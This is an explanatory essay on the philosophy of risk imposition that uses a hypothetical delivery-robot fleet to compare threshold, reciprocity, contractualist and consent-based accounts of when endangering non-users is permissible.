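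Critics reply that a right protects little if it gives way to someone's wish for toast. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible when low-risk Russian roulette is not. He points to intention, since the person with the revolver means to impose a risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the game only because somebody has promised him toast. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly any better. The robot company doesn't want to endanger anyone either, but it accepts the danger for the sake of its business.

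In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) examines the threshold alongside a version of the non-absolute right in which every infringement creates a duty to compensate. He argues that both have serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Compensation could become impractical. At $13 million per death, a person who imposed a one-in-a-billion risk by making toast would owe each endangered neighbour 1.3 cents, and finding and paying them would cost far more. Nozick thought that paying everyone for every risk would be fairer than leaving the risks to balance out, but enormously cumbersome. This difficulty is less of an excuse for a company that imposes a single measurable risk on a whole city.

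Smith proposes a different threshold, based on what he calls *normic* risk. A harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation. A death from Russian roulette needs none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast kills a neighbour, however, people will look for an explanation such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith's right protects people against harms that would be a fairly normal result of an action, however improbable they are. Whether the robots infringe this right depends on how they kill. If each death has to be explained by a broken sensor and a missed repair, the normic risk may be low, and the company could expect nine non-user deaths a year without infringing anyone's right. If the vision software overlooks an occasional pedestrian even when working as designed, a death might need no further explanation. So the right might permit one fleet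 and forbid another that kills equally often, which will seem odd to anyone who cares mainly about the people killed.

### Reciprocity of risk

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) proposes a tort law standard for compensating injuries that depends less on how large a risk is than on whether people impose it on one another. Under this standard, a victim has a right to compensation for injuries from a *nonreciprocal* risk, one that is different in kind from the risks the victim imposes in return and greater in degree. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owner is liable unless someone was negligent. A homeowner on the ground does not endanger the planes overhead, so if one crashes into the house, the plane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless.

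Fletcher explains other rules in the same way. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some danger for the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out. Someone who keeps a wild animal exceeds that shared level of risk and is liable for what the animal does. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a newly built reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where many landowners had mills and reservoirs of their own. He bases these rules on a right that everyone has to roughly the same security from risk. A court need not forbid a nonreciprocal risk, because society may need some people to bear more danger than others, but those people should be able to recover damages if they are injured.

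A company that deploys robots on public pavements is in a position like that of the aircraft's owner. A driver who endangers others also faces danger on the road, but the company imposes a risk of death that it cannot face itself. Pedestrians may occasionally damage a robot, but that is a far less serious risk. The subscribers, for whom the company runs the service, face the same one-in-a-million risk as everyone else, but non-users don't impose a similar risk on them by sending robots past their homes.

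The position could change as more people use the service. If nine in ten residents had deliveries by robot, the danger would look more like that of ordinary traffic, which most people both create and face. Simons points out that some people in traffic are only ever pedestrians. Children are the clearest example. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each may endanger others to a certain extent in exchange for letting them do the same. Nozick objects that a child who dies from one of these risks has received no comparable benefit. The fact that every adult was also exposed as a child does not help one who dies before growing up.

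Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. If he is right, the robot company's position hardly improves, because it can slow its robots down while most residents can't stay off the streets, and nearly all the benefits go to its subscribers.

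### A fair system of risk-taking

In Hansson's view, everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He calls the question of what can override it the *exemption problem*, and works towards an answer by correcting one rule after another, taking into account who benefits.

The simplest rule permits any risk that is outweighed by a benefit, no matter who receives the benefit. Hansson objects that a polluting factory in Sweden might then be acceptable because the whole country gains from it, although its neighbours bear all the health risks and get only a small share of the gains. Requiring that the benefit to each exposed person outweigh their risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop all car traffic, since a stranger's driving is no use to the people it endangers. Traffic becomes acceptable if people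 may impose the same risk on each other, so that others can drive near me because I can drive near them.

Most exchanges are less direct. A person might live next to a factory whose product they never buy, and use a product from a distant factory that endangers somebody else. Hansson therefore considers the whole social system in which people take and impose risks, and requires it to work to the advantage of each person exposed. That condition alone would still allow a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, so his final rule also requires fairness. Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability,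 which would matter to a resident who can't step out of a robot's way.

Taken by itself, the robot service fails this test. Each non-user bears a risk valued at $13 a year and gets nothing in return. The slower design reduces the burden to $6.50 but still gives non-users nothing.

Non-users could gain the missing advantage if the benefits spread beyond subscribers. Suppose the robots relieve traffic, which is worth an average of $10 a year to each non-user. The current design would still leave non-users $3 worse off on average, but the slower design, if it relieved traffic equally well, would leave them $3.50 better off. The advantage requirement would then favour the design that the cost–benefit analysis rejected. Whether the arrangement would be equitable is less clear, since each subscriber would gain roughly $400. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that people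 who care about fairness in accident law should pay more attention to how the burdens and benefits of risky activities are shared. An average gain of $10 doesn't show that they are shared equitably, because better traffic is worth little to someone who rarely travels.

Companies may claim much wider benefits, such as economic growth or better medicine. Oberdiek makes a general argument of this sort, which Simons illustrates with Amish farmers. They reject modern transport, but they too benefit from a principle that lets people impose risks of a similar size for similar benefits. Simons worries that this argument ends up adding together different people's interests, which Oberdiek rejects elsewhere. Hansson's test has a similar problem because he does not say how large the system is. A resident who gains thousands of dollars a year from roads, electricity and hospitals would still come out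 far ahead even if the robots left them $13 worse off. Almost any new risk would pass if the test counted those other benefits. A stricter version would compare each person's position with and without the new activity, unless the people who gain from it bear comparable risks for others elsewhere.

Exchanges of that kind can make a system fairer without making it safer. Suppose nine more companies start similar services, each serving a different million residents and adding the same risk. Every resident now has a subscription worth $500 and faces a ten-in-a-million yearly chance of death, valued at $130. Everyone is $370 better off and the risks are reciprocal, so the system seems to pass, but it kills 100 people a year instead of 10. Someone who thinks the number of deaths matters in itself will need another principle alongside Hansson's.

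In the variant where the robots replace delivery vans, deaths halve. If both risks are evenly spread, the reduction is worth $13 a year to each non-user, so the switch benefits everyone. That is a strong reason to switch, but it doesn't fully justify the remaining risk. If the vans served the same million subscribers, non-users were already bearing a risk for other people's deliveries, and the robots only halve it.

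The risks may also be uneven. Suppose a million residents walk almost everywhere, and the switch raises their yearly chance of death from one in a million to four in a million, while the average for everyone else falls from about 2.1 to 0.7 in a million. The city still expects ten fewer deaths, but under Hansson's test the company must also justify the switch to the walkers, who each bear an extra risk valued at $39 a year. It could show that they gain enough in other ways, or it could keep the robots off the pavements where they walk.

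## Justifying the risk to each person exposed

Hansson's test requires a system of risks to work to the advantage of each person exposed. *Contractualism* applies a similar concern for each person to moral questions in general. On this view, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. T. M. Scanlon developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and other philosophers have since disagreed about how to apply it to risk. Under contractualism, a company cannot answer a non-user's objection by pointing to the number of its satisfied customers.

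### How the test works

Scanlon's test starts with rival principles for a general kind of conduct. For the robot company, one principle might allow firms to run machines that occasionally kill passers-by, provided their customers save enough time, while another might forbid it.

The next step is to work out how each principle would affect people in different *standpoints*, such as a pedestrian's or a customer's. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that a standpoint comes with the reasons people in that position normally have, such as wanting to avoid injury. The company doesn't need to poll the residents, because a pedestrian who has never heard of the robots has the same objection to being run over as one who campaigns against them.

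A *complaint* is one person's own reason for rejecting a principle. Only these personal reasons count, and different people's complaints cannot be combined. "I would lose my job" is a complaint, but "the city's economy would shrink" is not. A complaint can also be about treatment, since people have reason to reject a principle that lets others discriminate against them, whatever the consequences. One person may combine several complaints of their own, as Suikkanen points out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019).

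A contractualist compares the strongest complaint against each principle. It is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones, a worker, is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, someone who added up everyone's well-being would leave him there. A contractualist would rescue him, because his pain is much worse than any single viewer's disappointment.

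### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Everyone in the transmitter room case knows who will suffer. When nobody knows this, contractualists disagree about what a complaint should be based on. *Ex ante* contractualists, including Aaron James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar, judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom it will harm, so they discount a possible death by its improbability. *Ex post* contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz and Korbinian Rüger, give full weight to the harms that some people can be expected to suffer.

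Suikkanen describes a case from Reibetanz in which the ex ante and ex post approaches give different answers. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. A villager could find the mine with a detector, but would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of a harm of size 10. That gives each a complaint of 0.1 against the villager's 1, so the villager may stay home. Ex post, the comparison is 10 against 1, so the villager must go out, which seems right.

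The ex ante answer looks better in a case of Frick's. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be made. The safe vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The risky one would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die from the risky vaccine, so an ex post contractualist has to choose the safe one, even though it would paralyse a leg in all million children.

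Frick asks what we would choose if only one child, Ann, needed the vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, so the safe vaccine gives Ann 8 and the risky one gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone concerned only with Ann's interests would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for each of the million children. If the choice is right for each of them, it is hard to see why it becomes wrong when we make it for all of them together. Whatever happens, we can tell every child that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

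This is the best argument for the ex ante approach, but it does little to help the robot company justify the risk. The vaccine's risks and benefits go to the same children, whereas a non-user considered alone would be better off with no robots at all. The company therefore can't say that it acted in that person's interest, only that a ban would burden subscribers more.

Rüger replies to Frick that not knowing who someone is shouldn't weaken that person's complaint. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass, and makes you fire at either the ordinary box or the other 25. Firing at the ordinary box will kill Zeta, who is inside. Firing at the others will disfigure the 25 people in them, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists of both kinds would spare Zeta. If the boxes are opaque and nobody,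 including the hostages, knows who is in which, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if you fire at the ordinary box and 9.52 if you fire at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let the person in the ordinary box die, just because the glass is opaque.

A similar problem could arise in the robot city if the software can't recognise one rare model of wheelchair and is almost certain to kill the only resident who uses it. If the company knows who that is, the resident's complaint is nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death. If it doesn't, each of the 10 million residents has a complaint discounted to a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Frick allows this discounting only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect people to spend, so a company couldn't escape its duties by refusing to look. But if a reasonable search fails to identify the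 resident, they are still in just as much danger.

Ex ante contractualists face another problem with rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand but terrible for a few people afterwards. One such rule would pick a small number of people at random for painful medical experiments that would benefit everybody else. Frick responds by requiring justification at every stage. Nobody could justify the experiment to a person already selected for it, so the rule fails. The robots meet this requirement more easily, because the company doesn't do anything at any stage that it knows will kill a particular person.

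### When a death is foreseeable

If any chance of killing someone counted as a death, ex post contractualists would face the paralysis problem again and have to forbid acts as ordinary as making toast. Endörfer avoids this by counting a harm in full only when it is foreseeable. In the simplest case, where n people each face the same risk, the harm becomes foreseeable when that risk reaches about 1/n, which makes the expected number of victims about one. Below that level, contractualists may discount the harm, though they disagree about how.

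Endörfer also describes a foreseeable harm as one where the chance of at least one victim is near one. The two descriptions don't quite match. If n people face independent risks of p each,

chance of at least one victim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Expected victims (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 9 | 99.99% |

When the expected number of victims is one, there is still a 37% chance that nobody is harmed. The table has no obvious cutoff between deaths that count in full and deaths that don't, and Steuwer doubts that any such cutoff could matter morally. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. A tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms neither can hardly change whether the toss is permissible.

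The robots are a clear case, since the last two rows of the table correspond to the slower and the current design. Most real products are harder to classify, partly because the result depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A fleet that kills one non-user every twenty years is below the threshold in any single year but well above it over a lifetime.

### Two verdicts on the robots

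*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) presents the choice between judging by outcomes and judging by prospects as a dilemma. If contractualists judge by outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If they judge by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost–benefit analysis. The robot city illustrates both problems.

The current design increases a non-user's risk of death by one in two million a year compared with the slower design. Avoiding that extra risk is worth $6.50 at the value the example assumes. The slower design would cost each subscriber $100 a year, or $93.50 after subtracting the value of the subscriber's own added safety. An ex ante contractualist compares one non-user's $6.50 with one subscriber's $93.50 and allows the current design. The same comparison also allows the service as a whole, because a ban would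 spare each non-user a risk valued at $13 but cost each subscriber several hundred dollars.

The cost–benefit analyst also chose the current design, but for a different reason, and would switch to the slower one if the city's population passed about 15.4 million while the individual risk stayed the same and there were still a million subscribers. With 100 million residents, the current design would kill 50 more people a year than the slower one. An ex ante contractualist would never switch, because each non-user's complaint would still be worth $6.50.

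The two tests also differ on how much the company must spend on safety in the original city. The analyst requires the slower design if it costs less than $65 per subscriber, but the ex ante contractualist requires it only if it costs less than $13. So when a risk is spread thinly over many people, refusing to add up their complaints can protect non-users less than adding them up does, which is awkward for a theory designed to stop the many from sacrificing the few.

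Contractualism gives more protection when the risk is concentrated. Suppose it all falls on the 10,000 people who live along the busiest routes. The slower design would then reduce each person's yearly chance of death by 1 in 2,000. That reduction is worth $6,500 at the same rate, and perhaps much more to people in that much danger, so it easily outweighs a subscriber's $100. The same reasoning explains why someone might prefer exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance of death over exposing one person to a 90% chance.

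Judged ex post, neither design is acceptable, because someone who never subscribed will almost certainly die under either. That person's complaint is far stronger than that of a subscriber who loses $500 worth of convenience. Even if the robots were nine times safer, they would still be expected to cause one non-user death a year.

Critics object that the same reasoning would ban air travel, because falling debris will eventually hit someone on the ground. Endörfer replies that compensation can remove the victim's objection if the victim survives, and accepts much of what the reasoning implies for cases where the victim dies. Perhaps we shouldn't route planes over homes, or set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths. Anyone who finds this too strict has to explain why convenience can justify a foreseeable death.

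### One policy across a whole fleet

The robots make 10 million deliveries a year and are expected to kill nine non-users, so each delivery has a less than one-in-a-million chance of killing one. Suppose human couriers did the same work at the same risk, each making 10,000 deliveries a year. Each courier would have about a 0.9% chance of killing a non-user in a given year, and most could work a whole career without doing so. The work would take a thousand couriers, each deciding separately to go to work, and none could foresee that their decision would lead to a death. The robot company makes one decision about the software that runs on every machine, and it can expect nine deaths a year as a result.

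An ex ante contractualist sees no difference between the couriers and a fleet, because each resident's risk is the same either way. For an ex post contractualist, replacing the couriers with a fleet seems to turn a thousand permissible activities into a single forbidden one. Steuwer thinks this counts against the ex post approach. In one of Steuwer's cases, polluted groundwater will cost every Californian a little finger unless officials add a chemical that carries a one-in-forty-million risk of death for each person. Across the state's forty million people, someone will probably die. In Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is only about 1%. The ex post test might then allow each county to use the chemical but forbid the state to, although every resident faces the same risk whoever decides.

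The robot company could exploit this by dividing itself into a hundred district firms, each with a 9% yearly chance of killing a non-user. An ex post contractualist can reply that the test applies to general principles, so what matters is the foreseeable result of allowing this kind of conduct everywhere. That reply covers the district firms, but it also covers the couriers and possibly people making toast, since toasters across a whole country will cause some fatal fires. The contractualist therefore needs a way to decide how broadly to describe the conduct. This is easier for software than for toast, because a developer can test one program and estimate what it will do across the whole fleet.

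Rare disasters raise another problem for the ex post approach. Robots might be perfectly safe except for a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update kills 10,000 residents. Each resident's risk is still one in a million and the expected number of deaths is still ten, but in almost every year nobody dies. If an ex post contractualist discounts deaths by the chance that anyone dies at all, the strongest complaint is now about a thousandth of what it was. A developer could therefore greatly weaken the complaints against it by making failures rarer and much larger. Steuwer uses a more extreme case, a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everyone in California, to argue that ex post contractualists can't both discount in this way and treat equal expected losses alike. The same problem arises for risks of human extinction.

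### Replacing the vans

In the variant where robots replace vans, the robots kill half as many people as the vans did. If both risks are spread evenly, nobody has an ex ante complaint about the switch. But suppose a robot kills a woman who might never have been near a van. The company could truthfully tell her family that the switch had reduced her risk, but it could not tell them that she would have died anyway.

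Ex post, her death gives her as strong a complaint against the robots as anyone could have. The people the vans would have killed have equally strong complaints against keeping the vans. Scanlon breaks such ties by counting the people on each side. Endörfer illustrates this with ambulances that are exempt from traffic rules, and so kill one person but save two. If we forbade the exemption, the second of those two could object that her life had made no difference to the decision. The vans would kill more people than the robots, so the same reasoning justifies the switch. Some critics doubt that contractualists can use this argument without adding up complaints after all.

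The tie-breaker only helps when there are deaths on both sides. If the city could do without these deliveries, an ex post contractualist would reject the vans as well as the robots. Endörfer similarly argues that ambulances shouldn't run red lights to bring someone medicine for a cold.

The ex ante approach can also be stricter than the ex post approach. Suppose again that the switch endangers a million frequent walkers and makes everyone else safer on average. If the vans served subscribers just as well, a walker's $39 complaint about the switch would outweigh a typical other resident's complaint of about $19 about keeping the vans. An ex ante contractualist would therefore keep the vans, even though ten more people would die each year, while the supposedly stricter ex post contractualist would allow the robots.

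### Combining the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to keep what is attractive in both approaches. On this view, people judge a principle after its effects are known, and they can object both to any harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver can object to the danger as well as the death, and one who is narrowly missed can still object to the danger.

In the vaccine case, a child who received the safe vaccine can object to having a paralysed leg and to having been certain to get one. A child whom the risky vaccine failed to protect can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1% risk of death. If the certainty of paralysis is a serious enough complaint in itself, the first child's combined complaint is stronger, and we should choose the risky vaccine. Suikkanen reaches this result without discounting anyone's death.

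This approach explains how a pure risk can give someone a complaint, and it still treats the people who die as more than small probabilities. But its verdicts depend on how much weight risks receive. Suikkanen doesn't settle that, and argues instead that some version of the view will match the correct verdicts, whatever they are. A theory that can be adjusted to give either answer is little help to a company that wants to know whether it may run its robots. Permitting the robots would also require extreme weights. The certainty of losing a $500 convenience would have to be bad enough to make up the whole difference between that loss and a death.

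### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

Steuwer thinks the real disagreement is about whose complaints count. In a case adapted from Michael Otsuka, a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. The first will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose a leg. The second will spread dust over forty million Californians and kill the one who has a particular genetic trait. Nobody knows who has the trait, but it is already a definite person, and the dust is certain to kill them. Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full and would sacrifice Johnson's leg.

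Now suppose that a roulette wheel will pick the Californian at random. Before the wheel spins, "the person the wheel will pick" doesn't refer to anybody in particular, so its victim is merely *luckless*, not *doomed* like the victim of the dust. Nobody faces more than a one-in-forty-million risk, so Steuwer would save the leg.

A wartime story that Steuwer takes from Anatol Rapoport suggests that people care about this difference. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have been chosen by lot to fly one-way missions with heavier bomb loads, and the rest would have stayed safe. The plan would have raised the average chance of survival to one in two, but it was rejected. Steuwer's explanation is that it would have sent half the pilots to certain death.

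On this account, the resident with the unrecognisable wheelchair has a full complaint even if the company can't identify them, which improves on Frick's approach. But Steuwer treats ordinary road accidents as random, and collisions between robots and pedestrians seem random in the same way. The robots would then be permissible however many people they killed, because the victims would count as unlucky.

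Steuwer accepts a similar result, and would still save Bob Johnson's leg if the wheel killed ten Californians instead of one. Steuwer limits this by allowing contractualism to be overridden when enough lives are at stake, but doesn't say how many. It also seems strange that the reason for a failure should matter so much. Two faults might each kill one resident a year, the first because of a trait the victim already has and the second by chance. Residents who don't know the cause have no reason to fear one fault more than the other.

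### Identified victims and people who may not exist

People often do more for an *identified victim*, someone they can already point to, than for statistical victims. Suikkanen discusses a case of Frick's in which a miner, Gareth, is trapped underground. A mining company can spend its money on rescuing him or on safety measures that would cut each of 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. On the ex ante view, Gareth's near-certain death outweighs a two-percentage-point reduction in any other miner's risk, so the company should rescue him, even if there were a million other miners and the safety measures would save 20,000 of them. Frick finds that hard to accept, and concludes that what we owe to each individual is only one part of morality.

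Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) gives a different reason for favouring some victims. In one example, you must choose between two acts. In *Gun*, you point a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person and pull the trigger once. In *Box*, you destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Each act has a one-in-six chance of killing one person, so the choice may seem not to matter.

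Zameska argues that a contractualist who judges by outcomes must destroy the box rather than pull the trigger. If someone is inside the box, either choice is justifiable, because two people face the same harm and you can spare only one. If the box is empty, pulling the trigger endangers a real person without sparing anyone, and you couldn't justify that to the person in front of the gun. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable in both cases. Standpoints are only a device for thinking about real people whose identities we don't know, so a standpoint that nobody occupies gives nobody a complaint.

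Zameska's argument depends on whether somebody exists, and having a name or a face is only evidence of that. The argument therefore gives less support for favoring identified victims than it first appears to. The other miners exist just as certainly as Gareth does. So do the 9 million non-users in the robot city, some of whom will almost certainly die. A company can't use the argument to discount those deaths as merely statistical.

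The argument matters more when a machine can't detect whether anyone is there. Suppose a robot's brakes fail on a slope, and it can either pass a pedestrian, with a one-in-six chance of killing them, or crush a tent that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska's reasoning implies that it should hit the tent. But if the tent might hold a hundred people, giving priority to the person who certainly exists seems to require the robot to risk killing all hundred to spare one pedestrian a one-in-six chance of death. Zameska accepts that this looks implausible, but attributes it to contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints.

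The Gun and Box case also involves equal harms, but most real choices don't. A robot might have to choose between bruising the pedestrian and possibly killing someone in the tent. Zameska suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that there is anyone to make it, so a death in the tent would count as a sixth of a death. That would still be far worse than a bruise, so the robot should steer towards the pedestrian. Zameska offers this only as a sketch, and notes that people rarely know such probabilities outside thought experiments.

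## What consent can and cannot settle

Consent depends on what people actually decide, whereas a contractualist can judge whether the robots are permissible without speaking to any resident. A spectator who gets punched has a complaint that a boxer who agreed to the fight doesn't. If every non-user agreed to the robots' risk, the company could justify that risk to each of them regardless of how much its subscribers gained.

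### What valid consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person who consents agrees to let someone do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A patient who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer examination hasn't agreed to be touched for any other reason.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) sets out what makes such an agreement valid in medical ethics. The person must be capable of making the decision, must receive and understand the relevant information, and must choose freely. European data protection law also lets people withdraw their consent at any time. A free choice requires a real option to refuse, and the parking attendant in Arizona could refuse only by walking off the job.

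Valid consent doesn't always settle whether a risk is acceptable. Research regulations set no limit on the risks consenting adults may take, but Segal and Wendler (2024) report in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that most review committees still consider some risks too high.

### Giving every resident a veto

To get actual consent, the robot company would have to explain the risk to 9 million non-users, some of whom are small children or have advanced dementia and can't consent. All the others would have to agree. Even if each non-user had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 8,000. Residents who didn't mind the robots might also refuse in the hope of a payment, since the service is worth $500 million a year to its subscribers.

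Medical researchers would face the same problem if they needed consent from everyone their work might affect. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that almost any clinical trial affects outsiders, even if only by making parking harder near the clinic. If outsiders had the same right to refuse as participants, a single objector could prevent the trial, or end it later by withdrawing consent.

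Steel also argues that not everyone can have a right to refuse. Suppose someone must either go for a drive, which slightly increases a pedestrian's risk of death, or stay in their upstairs flat, which slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. The pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto.

The robot company could avoid this problem by not launching its service. A city choosing between robots and vans is closer to Steel's case. People who walk everywhere might veto the robots, and people who live on busy roads might veto the vans. If the city banned both, more residents would drive to the shops and endanger each other.

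### Silence on a public street

*Tacit consent* is consent that people give through their conduct, without saying so. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who so much as travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. A robot company could similarly argue that people accept the risk by walking on streets where they know there are robots.

Silence can sometimes count as consent. In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, the chairman of a board announces a new time for a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed, because they understood the question, had time to answer it and would have lost little by objecting. Nobody has asked pedestrians anything, however, and they can refuse only by staying indoors. David Hume made a similar reply to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He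 thought we might as well say that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's authority by not jumping overboard.

Tacit consent is more plausible when people can easily stay away. Someone who walks past a clear warning sign to watch a demonstration at a fenced test track has accepted some risk, but a person who lives on a delivery robot's route hasn't. Pedestrians who accept the risks of ordinary traffic but don't know that it now includes robots haven't accepted the added risk either.

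### What people would have agreed to

Hospitals treat unconscious accident victims without waiting for permission. One justification is *hypothetical consent*, meaning that the patients would have agreed if asked. This is convincing because the patients can't answer and the treatment is for their own good. Neither condition holds for non-users of AI systems, who can answer and are put at risk for someone else's benefit.

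Whether non-users would agree also depends on what we imagine them to know. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone in the city, would accept the robots because they are worth $37 a year on average. A self-interested resident who knows they will never subscribe would refuse the robots, but would accept them as a replacement for the vans if the risks from both were spread evenly.

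Even in that case, the imagined agreement adds little to the argument. The robots are good for the resident because they are safer than the vans, and we could say that without mentioning consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. If a competent patient refuses an operation that most people would accept, the surgeon can't go ahead on the grounds that a more sensible patient would have agreed.

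### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers have long asked for consent, but mostly from the people who take part in their studies. They use the term *bystanders* for outsiders whom a study endangers. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, an informal review of guidelines and scholarship, finds that some sources barely consider bystanders while others protect them more strictly than participants.

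A panel set a strict standard when it considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could consent, but they might infect sexual partners, and Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues concluded in *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (2017) that the risk to outsiders had to be near zero, because outsiders generally can't know about it, protect themselves from it or consent to it. Researchers could not yet show that the risk would be that low. Laboratories had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, while most studies of this kind confine volunteers for no more than ten days. The panel therefore advised against a trial at that time. A Zika trial later took place, and Works in Progress' *Life in the time of Zika* (2024) is an account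 by a man who volunteered for one.

"Near zero" could refer to each person's risk or to the chance that anyone at all is harmed. A one-in-a-million yearly risk is arguably near zero for each resident of the robot city. But Shah and colleagues wanted researchers to demonstrate that the risks to outsiders were unlikely to materialise, and the robots will almost certainly kill someone. They would have to be about 900 times safer to have only a 1% chance of killing any non-user in a year.

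A near-zero limit can also place a heavy burden on research volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how researchers can meet the limit by strictly isolating them. If the limit applied to every minor risk, it would rule out most research, much as a universal veto would.

A more lenient standard compares the risk with the risks of daily life. Ethicists developed it for people who can't consent for themselves, and *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* supports it for research on children. Applied to bystanders, it would let a study expose them to about as much danger as they already face in daily life. The robots would probably meet this standard in a city where delivery vans had been killing twice as many people.

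One objection to judging new risks against everyday ones is that ordinary life includes dangers nobody should have to face. People also run many everyday risks for their own benefit, such as driving to work, while a robot that endangers them just as much offers them nothing in return. If regulators assess each new risk separately, a hundred companies could each pass while together making the streets far more dangerous.

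It is also unclear whose everyday risks should set the limit. Shah and colleagues considered running the Zika trial in a region where the virus was already spreading, since volunteers there might face less danger inside the trial than outside it. They found several problems, including that the trial could reintroduce the virus to the community or bring in a new strain. If each district's existing dangers set the limit for new ones, a company could send its riskiest robots to the districts with the worst traffic.

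These standards limit the risk to bystanders rather than requiring their consent, which seems to treat them as less important than participants. Steel credits the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, a member of the Zika panel, with pointing out that the two groups appear to be moral equals but receive different protection. In *Using, risking, and consent*, Walen (2020) defends the difference, arguing that researchers use participants as a means of gaining knowledge and so must normally get their consent before exposing them to substantial risks. Researchers don't use bystanders this way, so they may more often expose them to similar risks without consent.

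Walen's distinction only partly helps the robot company. A robot on a routine delivery doesn't need pedestrians, and would work better if the pavement were empty. But a company that sends robots into crowds to learn how pedestrians react, and trains its software on the results, is using those pedestrians. On Walen's reasoning, they are more like research participants, and the company would normally need their consent before exposing them to substantial risk. The distinction can seem irrelevant to pedestrians, because a collision hurts just as much whether the robot was making a delivery or collecting data.

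### Testing AI on the public

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) regard pedestrians as test subjects. They argue that developers who test dangerous systems in public should adopt three protections from medical research.

Under the principle of informed consent, developers would tell people that they are part of an experiment, describe its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner illustrate this with Facebook's experiment on the emotions of 689,003 users. The researchers had counted the users' agreement to a general data policy as consent. Facebook could have asked each user individually, but a company testing vehicles on a public road can't ask everyone who might cross it. Millar and Heppner leave open how developers should put their principles into practice.

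The other two principles don't depend on reaching each person. Medical researchers normally can't deny participants the best proven treatment to test a new one, and Millar and Heppner would similarly forbid developers to remove existing safeguards. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system while testing its own software. An insurance industry researcher thought the system might have prevented her death. Developers would also have to report harmful incidents, and could agree in advance to halt a test if harm passed a set threshold.

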